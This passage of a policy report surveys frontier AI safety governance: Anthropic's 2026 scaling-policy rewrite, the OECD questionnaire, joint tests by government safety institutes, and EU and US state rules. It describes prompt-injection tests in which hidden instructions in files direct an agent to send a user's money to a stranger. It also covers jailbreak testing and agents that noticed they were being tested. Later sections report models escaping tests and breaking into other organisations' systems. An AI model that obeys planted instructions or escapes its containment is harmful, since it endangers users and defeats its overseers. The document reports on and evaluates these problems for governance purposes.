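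Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model in two situations. It will delay while it has a clear lead over every competitor. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have good safety measures, until it can match them. Both promises apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In a close race with at least one careless competitor, when commercial pressure to continue would be strongest, Anthropic may pause but has not promised to.

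Williams and Freund see this as the main drawback of the rewrite. A company that broke a pledge to pause would have faced public criticism and perhaps a regulator. They expect much less reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead. An actual pause would also have been a convincing warning to governments. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The Future of Life Institute found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are consistent with this worry but do not prove that those companies were following Anthropic.

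However, the old pledge was weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself more tightly than it had. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that the company would pause, ended up mildly in favour of the new version because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

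They also point out that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Such decisions had also become difficult. For example, the threshold for automated AI research covered models that could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the decision was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. It also dropped the duty to explain, once a model crossed the old threshold, how the company had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it had promised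 separately.

The new threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has become twice as fast, plausibly because of automation. "Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one, which more than doubles the yearly gain because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At twice the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. The company has revised this definition twice since February and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice.

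The argument from competition is strongest for measures that are expensive and could slow a company down, such as keeping out foreign intelligence services, and much weaker for cheap ones. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised unconditionally to fund its safety goals at a minimum level, or to get the board's approval before releasing its most capable models. Neither would put it far behind a competitor. They also think a company that blames the lack of common rules should campaign harder for such rules.

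### Compared with ordinary risk management

Other industries have managed dangerous products for decades. Ziosi and colleagues divide their usual process into five stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable, and reducing them until they are. In the planning stage, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, before it knows the results for a particular product.

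*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, using international standards such as ISO 31000 for general risk management and ISO 14971 for medical devices. The frameworks often left out the reasons for choosing a threshold and did not explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

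Both gaps affected the decision on Opus 4. Anthropic's tests showed that the model was better than its predecessor at certain biology tasks, but did not measure how much more likely an attack had become or how far the filters reduced that likelihood. Anthropic could therefore decide that the model needed stronger safeguards, but it had no stated limit for judging whether the remaining risk was low enough. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk also lacks such a limit.

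The frameworks do some things better than the standards. They specify which abilities should trigger extra tests and safeguards, and several provide for outsiders to test or attack a model, which risk-management standards rarely do. Companies can also update them quickly, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. But a standard changes only after many parties agree, so no single company can relax it because a deadline is approaching.

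The standards assign final responsibility for risk to top management and oversight to a separate body. Anthropic's arrangement is roughly the same. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Trust. OpenAI has a board committee in a supervisory role. Most frameworks do not make clear whether the people responsible will have enough staff and money, so Anthropic's figure of 5 to 10% for security was unusually specific.

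Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite brought it closer to ordinary risk management by requiring it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it, which is much closer to a judgement about risk than a list of test scores is. But the rewrite also moved Anthropic away from the ordinary practice of managing a risk until it is acceptable. Anthropic can now conclude that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and still proceed, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to it. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

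Outsiders play a limited role in Anthropic's process. Anthropic must get an independent review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the threshold for AI research and redactions prevent the public from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but does not judge whether the resulting decisions were safe.

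## Checking across borders: the G7 reports and the institutes' joint tests

Anthropic and OpenAI test their models in different ways and against different thresholds. A government that wants to compare the two companies has little information, particularly if both are based abroad. Since 2023, governments have tried two ways of making safety measures comparable between countries. Companies answer the same questions about their practices, and government institutes test the same models and work out why their results differ.

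### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, according to Brookings, an American think tank. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The following year, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor organisations that chose to follow the code (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). The resulting public questionnaire, built around the code's 11 actions, opened in February 2025 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*).

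According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the first version covered seven areas: risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication (such as marking AI-generated images), safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full and encourages organisations to update them every year.

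By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, many of which had reported twice. Besides AI developers, these included the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Only six of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had filed a report: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and xAI had not, nor had any organisation from China.

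The OECD launched a simpler second version on 28 May 2026, mainly to attract small and medium-sized businesses. It has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use them, and it covers AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, according to OECD (2026). Six months later, fewer than half had a 2026 report on the list. Mistral had still not filed one, and Amazon's only report dated from October 2025. Wider participation may help buyers of AI products, but more reports from small businesses would add little information about frontier risk.

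### What the answers can and cannot show

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed the reports of the first 20 organisations. Many of them attacked their own models to find weaknesses, and some used AI tools to understand how the models behaved. The organisations differed in which risks concerned them and in how they identified risks. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) attributed part of this variation to the loosely structured questionnaire. He also noted that companies often mentioned European Union law as an influence on their policies.

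Suppose two companies fill in a questionnaire about how they protect their model weights. One answers that it "restricts access to authorised staff". The other answers that 40 employees may request access and that a second person must approve every request. A reader can see that the second answer is more specific, and can ask the first company why it has no two-person rule.

The reader can't tell whether the second company follows its rule, or whether the first has a stricter one that it did not mention. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the access logs with the list of approvals and try to reach the weights without a second person. The questionnaire doesn't provide for such checks. The OECD does not review or verify the answers before it publishes them, and it tells organisations to leave out confidential information, which may include details an auditor would need. A specific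 answer still has some value, because a former employee could publicly contradict it.

Brookings recommended clarifying who the reports are for and verifying their contents more rigorously. The second version gives the answers more structure, which should make them easier to compare, but the OECD still leaves their accuracy entirely to the organisations that submit them.

### Governments as testers

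Direct testing could avoid this dependence on companies' own accounts. Governments had set out a plan for it in a statement on safety testing on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government issued the text as a chair's statement, which nobody signed. Its list of participating governments and companies did not include China.

The participants wanted models tested before and after release for risks to national security, public safety and society. Each government would make sure that outside evaluators tested the frontier models developed in its country. It would then share the results, where it could do so safely, with the countries where people would use the models. This would help a country that depends on American models and cannot test them itself. But it would depend on the developer handing over the model and the home government passing on the results, and the statement obliged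 neither to do so.

The British and American institutes obtained access by agreement with the companies. In August 2024, the American institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to their major new models before and after release. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that by November the two institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model. No law in either country required developers to submit their models for such tests, and Hersey noted that Britain seemed to be moving away from the idea of requiring it. Voluntary access lets specialists examine a model before its release, but the institute has no legal remedy if a company offers too little time or withholds a version without safeguards.

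### The international network

On 20 November 2024, the American government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco and became the network's first chair. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). The membership is close to the group that discussed testing at Bletchley, but Kenya has joined, and Germany and Italy are represented only through the European Union.

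The network has published three joint tests:

| Date | Models | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity (Mistral Large only) | Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia |
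| July 2025 | Several unnamed models, open and closed | Agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, Britain, Australia, France, South Korea, European Union |

### November 2024: one model, three different scores

The institutes ran the first test as a trial to find out whether three laboratories would get the same result from the same model. They used three public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), although they knew that current models had almost mastered two of them.

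The institutes' results on the mathematics problems differed at first. The American institute measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%, although the American and Singaporean teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, the teams traced the differences to the software that extracted the final answer and to limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

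The teams' scores differed more on the reading test, and the gap was not due to a mistake. The test is scored out of 100, based on both how much of the correct answer the model gives and how much of what it gives is correct. The British team used basic instructions with no examples and measured 73.3. Singapore added four examples and measured 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent longer improving its instructions, and measured 82.7 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

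If a regulation had set a limit at 80, only the American institute would have found that the model exceeded it. A capability threshold therefore needs both a number and a testing procedure that specifies how hard testers should try to bring out the model's best performance.

### February 2025: ten languages

For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. Australia repeated the test in Mandarin and Japan in Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Native speakers then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and the institutes compared their judgements with automatic grades from a third language model.

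*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports average acceptability rates of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Most languages scored slightly below English. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili only about half of at least one model's answers on jailbreaking tests were acceptable. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 percentage points below the best language with one model and 14 points below it with the other.

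The automatic grader's verdicts differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Its most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. One prompt asked whether a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model recommended consulting a professional but also explained which part of the hair the test would need. The grader accepted this answer, but the human reviewer thought its tone and detail encouraged the act.

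National law also affected the judgements. Canada's reviewers assessed the Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to be malicious no longer made sense under Canadian law. So two countries can use the same prompts and grading guide and still disagree, for good reasons, about what counts as harmful.

In the cybersecurity part, the British institute tested Mistral Large on 40 multi-step tasks and more than 130,000 shorter prompts, using a public benchmark and one France had developed for its own use. This time the institutes agreed beforehand on their instructions to the model, so they did not have to reconcile their results afterwards (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

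The network warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was safe to release. Vij and colleagues do not say which of the two models scored lower. The omission makes sense for an exercise about methods, but it means customers of Mistral or Google could not use the results to press for better safeguards.

### July 2025: agents

The third test was the network's largest. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led. Two models, acting as agents, were given 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group contained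 traps, such as a password in a file of messages that the agent was supposed to post online. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not affect real accounts.

On average, the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. Both figures are lower than those for ordinary conversation in the second test, although the models and tasks were different. The figures reflect more than safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. A more skilful agent might therefore pass more tasks without being more reluctant to commit fraud.

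The differences between languages are also uncertain. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 percentage points in either direction. Each result came from a single run, and Seah and colleagues relied more on patterns of behaviour than on exact percentages.

In one of those patterns, agents tested in English appeared to recognise at least seven times that they were in a simulation. One agent was asked to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, and it did so while describing the task as an exercise. Its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with a real form. The automatic graders also did worse than in the second test. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and both were usually too lenient.

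Several institutes changed parts of the set-up on purpose. France tried another model and rewrote the grader's instructions. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models generally passed more tasks than smaller ones, with one exception in the fraud tasks.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two open models on two public benchmarks. One model became less accurate at higher temperature settings, while the other hardly changed. Raising the limit on the text the agents could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no additional successes. Faults in the test computers affected 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate their ability (UK AISI's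 *International joint testing exercise*).

### Which countries ran the tests

A country can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined every member's role in the three exercises, the only ones the network had published by October 2026. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises.

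Kenya's institute reviewed answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise, and in the third it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and provided the scoring guide. The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the reviewers best able to notice the errors had little control over the grading. Canada's similar role suggests that national income does not fully explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may omit some contributions and do not show whether either country wanted to do more.

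They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would also make the results more trustworthy abroad, since a government that has only translated the questions has to rely on another government's report of the answers. Repeating tests independently, as Australia and Japan did, is an easier first step.

The United States helped lead the first exercise and commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second. It does not appear among the participants in the third, the only exercise the network devoted entirely to agents, even though the US institute has the closest ties to most of the leading developers.

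### A new name and a list of good practices

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the network's evolving priorities and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with AI. British officials stressed that public trust would help people adopt the technology. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced in February 2026 that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement (NIST (2026)).

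That month the network published eight points on which its members agreed (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before designing it;
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its typical one;
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
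- describe each evaluation separately;
- state the main findings in language that policymakers can follow;
- estimate the uncertainty and make the tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Much of this reflects what went wrong in the joint tests. The members also listed five unsettled questions. By the time they met again in Seoul in July 2026, individual institutes had published their own answers to three of them, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

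| Open question in February 2026 | Answer from a member |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations start from a risk model, a theory of how an ability could lead to harm? | None |
| What should evaluators with limited resources do first? | France: identify the decision that the result will inform, and begin with light tests |
| What should evaluators share? | Canada: as much as possible, except details such as weapons data and jailbreaks |
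| How flexible should report templates be? | None |
| How should evaluators test a whole system and not only the model? | Singapore: build realistic environments and combine automatic and human grading |

The first question matters most for safety thresholds because a risk model links a test score to a likely harm, a step that developers' frameworks often leave out.

The network also completed its first detailed guide in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) resolves part of the disagreement in the first joint test. Evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria, but they may give models different instructions when testing for the best each can do. They should also compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample.

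The guide covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards and agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Developers need most of these to decide whether a model can help a beginner make a weapon or can break into a computer without guidance. The network intends to work on agents next.

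### Methods first, or methods instead?

One view is that governments need common methods before they can have common rules. The joint tests support this view for numerical limits. Three capable institutes got results that differed by more than nine points on a reading test, and measuring agents is harder than measuring reading. A company found to have broken a legal limit on such evidence could reasonably blame the testers.

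But many useful rules do not depend on an exact score. Governments could agree on how many weeks an institute should have with a model before its release, or how soon to send the results to other countries where people will use the model. They could also require a second institute to repeat any test that would justify releasing a dangerous model. The Bletchley participants accepted the general idea of sharing results in 2023, when the methods were much less mature.

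The network had no authority over developers before or after it dropped "safety" from its name, so the change did not release any company from its duties. But the change does add to the worry that measurement has replaced commitments on safety. It also made sense for the institutes to practice on models that anyone can download, because they needed no developer's permission and exposed few secrets. The British and American institutes could still test unreleased models separately.

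The more serious problem is that no government has said what should happen once the methods are good enough. Ministers promised in Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds. The network would be an obvious place to do the technical work, but its published guidance contains no thresholds and no date for proposing any.

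## The European Union's code of practice: commitments with a regulator behind them

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gave developers of the most capable models legal duties without waiting for governments to agree on methods or thresholds. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, details how developers can meet those duties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them. Many of the code's measures resemble the Seoul promises, but a company that breaks them now has to answer to the Commission.

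The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in Europe (see the law firm Hogan Lovells' chart, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024), which gives the Commission a contact.

### Which models count as posing systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training content. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", the law's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, including dangers to public health and security.

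A model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is equally capable or influential (European Commission's *Article 51*). It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A simple majority of the panel must support an alert (Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

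A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross the line. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights in a language model by the number of tokens it trains on, and then by six. For an invented model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25,

which is just over the threshold. The developer must then notify the Commission. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, and the Commission decides.

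Article 55 of the Act gives providers of these models four further duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on it to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattacks.

None of the four contains a number or names a particular safeguard. Legislators left that to the code.

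### Who wrote the code, and what signing it does

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Bengio and Schaake, who both had roles at or after Bletchley, were among the chairs of the safety and security chapter. The vice-chairs included Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who have co-written research on risk management and thresholds for frontier AI. Two other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

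Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the code to demonstrate that it meets its duties, but only following a formal European standard would give it a legal presumption that it does, according to the text of Article 55 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Companies that follow neither the code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

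### Where the safety chapter is more exact than Seoul

The Seoul signatories could choose which dangers to cover, but the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a framework to cover at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must therefore cover cyberattacks, which Anthropic's own policy leaves out, but the signatory may do so in a separate document for the Commission.

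For each of these dangers, the company must define measurable risk tiers that refer to what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, and the company must estimate when it will reach the next tier. It therefore has to plan for a more dangerous model before it has one, a requirement that was only implicit in the Seoul text.

METR's *Exemple de Cadre de Sécurité et de Sûreté*, a sample framework based on the code's third draft and written for an imaginary developer, shows what a tier could look like. A model reaches the chemical and biological weapons tier if its expert-level advice considerably raises the chance that non-experts will succeed in developing, acquiring or using a weapon able to kill more than 100 people. Before releasing such a model, the developer would check the identity of anyone who wanted its advanced chemistry and biology functions. The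 word "considerably" makes the threshold imprecise, despite the exact number of deaths. METR also concedes that scores on the suggested tests do not correspond clearly to an ability to cause real harm, so the developer would still need to decide which score counts as reaching the tier.

After testing, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed some abilities or safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. As under the Seoul commitments, the company sets its own limit, but under the code it has to show its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

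Safeguards must be robust against people who try to defeat them, for example by jailbreaking or fine-tuning the model. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring requests and answers, and giving access in stages. It sets no success rate, so the questions from the invented filter example (how many attempts, by how skilled an attacker, and with how many false alarms) remain unanswered.

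The final code is less strict on security than the draft. METR's sample framework requires every covered model to meet at least the third of RAND's five security levels. The final code instead asks each company to state a "security goal", naming the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, as well as outside attackers who do not work for a state. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protecting unreleased weights and preventing unauthorised network access among the measures that follow from this goal. Anthropic's Level 3 standard excludes many insiders from the attackers it covers, so it is doubtful whether the standard would satisfy the code.

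The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk before release, whereas earlier commitments left external evaluation optional. A signatory can skip this step if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for evaluators and found none suitable. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as a reasonable search. There are few qualified evaluators, so some companies may well use the exception for failed searches.

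The company puts the results in a model report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it has good reasons and submits an interim version. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy, while the public gets at most a summary. Outsiders may therefore learn less than from the Seoul promises, which relied on publication, but a regulator learns more.

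### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Act's phrase "without undue delay" would leave plenty of room for argument. The code replaces it with a number of days, depending on the harm:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
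| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should make companies more willing to report, though act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

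The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so it does not start if an agent breaks into another organisation's systems and nobody notices. The deadlines also work only if the company keeps good logs, because the traces of an incident are easily lost or overwritten before anyone looks for them.

### Who signed and who refused

About two dozen companies had signed the code by the beginning of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but by signing, it made much the same commitment to a regulator instead of the public.

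Google signed, but its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, particularly if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright chapter an overreach. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

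Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act requires. He was partly right. Article 55, for example, requires evaluations but does not expressly say that outsiders must carry them out, whereas the code does. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has since described the use of external experts as an obligation under the Act itself (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)), though a company that has not signed the code might dispute that.

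Refusing to sign the code does not release Meta from any of the four duties. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Companies that don't sign therefore have more freedom to choose their methods, but more work to do to prove that those methods are adequate.

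None of the large Chinese developers was on the August 2025 list, but the same rules apply to them if they place their models on the EU market.

### What the Commission can do

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for providers of new models, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This exception matters little at the frontier because developers replace their best models within months.

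Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a process of escalation. The Commission normally begins with a request for information, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can demand access to the model and evaluate it. It can then require the company to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

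A company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can also face a fine. The cap is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an invented company with a turnover of $40 billion, it comes to

0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion,

or about eleven days of revenue, which may or may not deter a company in a race to release its next model. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. Below that level the fixed amount applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory lose 15% of it.

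These are maximums, and the actual fine depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The same cap applies to a company that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. A company can therefore be fined as much for withholding a document as for failing to protect the model, which gives it a strong reason to answer.

To help it find violations, the AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with a provider to report them, and another channel for businesses that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A whistleblower who knows that a company skips its own tests may be more useful to the Office than a well-written model report.

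### The first requests

The AI Office used its powers within the first month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters requesting information to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers in dealings with the Office, so the earlier date is probably right for at least some providers.

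In its letters, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data summaries. These companies had neither published proper summaries nor taken part in informal talks. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions on safety, which Virkkunen said covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use (Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026)). One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. Chinese companies also received letters (Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)).

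By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. The Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control and whether people can still monitor what advanced models do.

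OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. On 6 November the Office sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

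Three days later, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, stricter deadlines will not help much until companies improve their monitoring, because they cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

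The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests, was still assessing the replies and had not fined anyone.

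### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The escapes happened during tests, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this means the Commission cannot act on them. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also see a gap that leaves people unprotected.

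The Commission disagrees. Regnier said it can enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Article 55 supports this, since it requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the escapes could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

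This argument looks strongest for a model that the company already sells in Europe, because the duties clearly apply to it. It is weaker for a model that has never been released. However, both companies signed the code, which commits them to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They could hardly argue that they had never accepted responsibility for that stage. It is unclear whether a court would treat a breach of that commitment as a breach of the Act.

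### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have their own laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The invented model with 200 billion weights would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

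They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general enforces the law, which sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. For the company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum European fine would be 1,200 times that amount.

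New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

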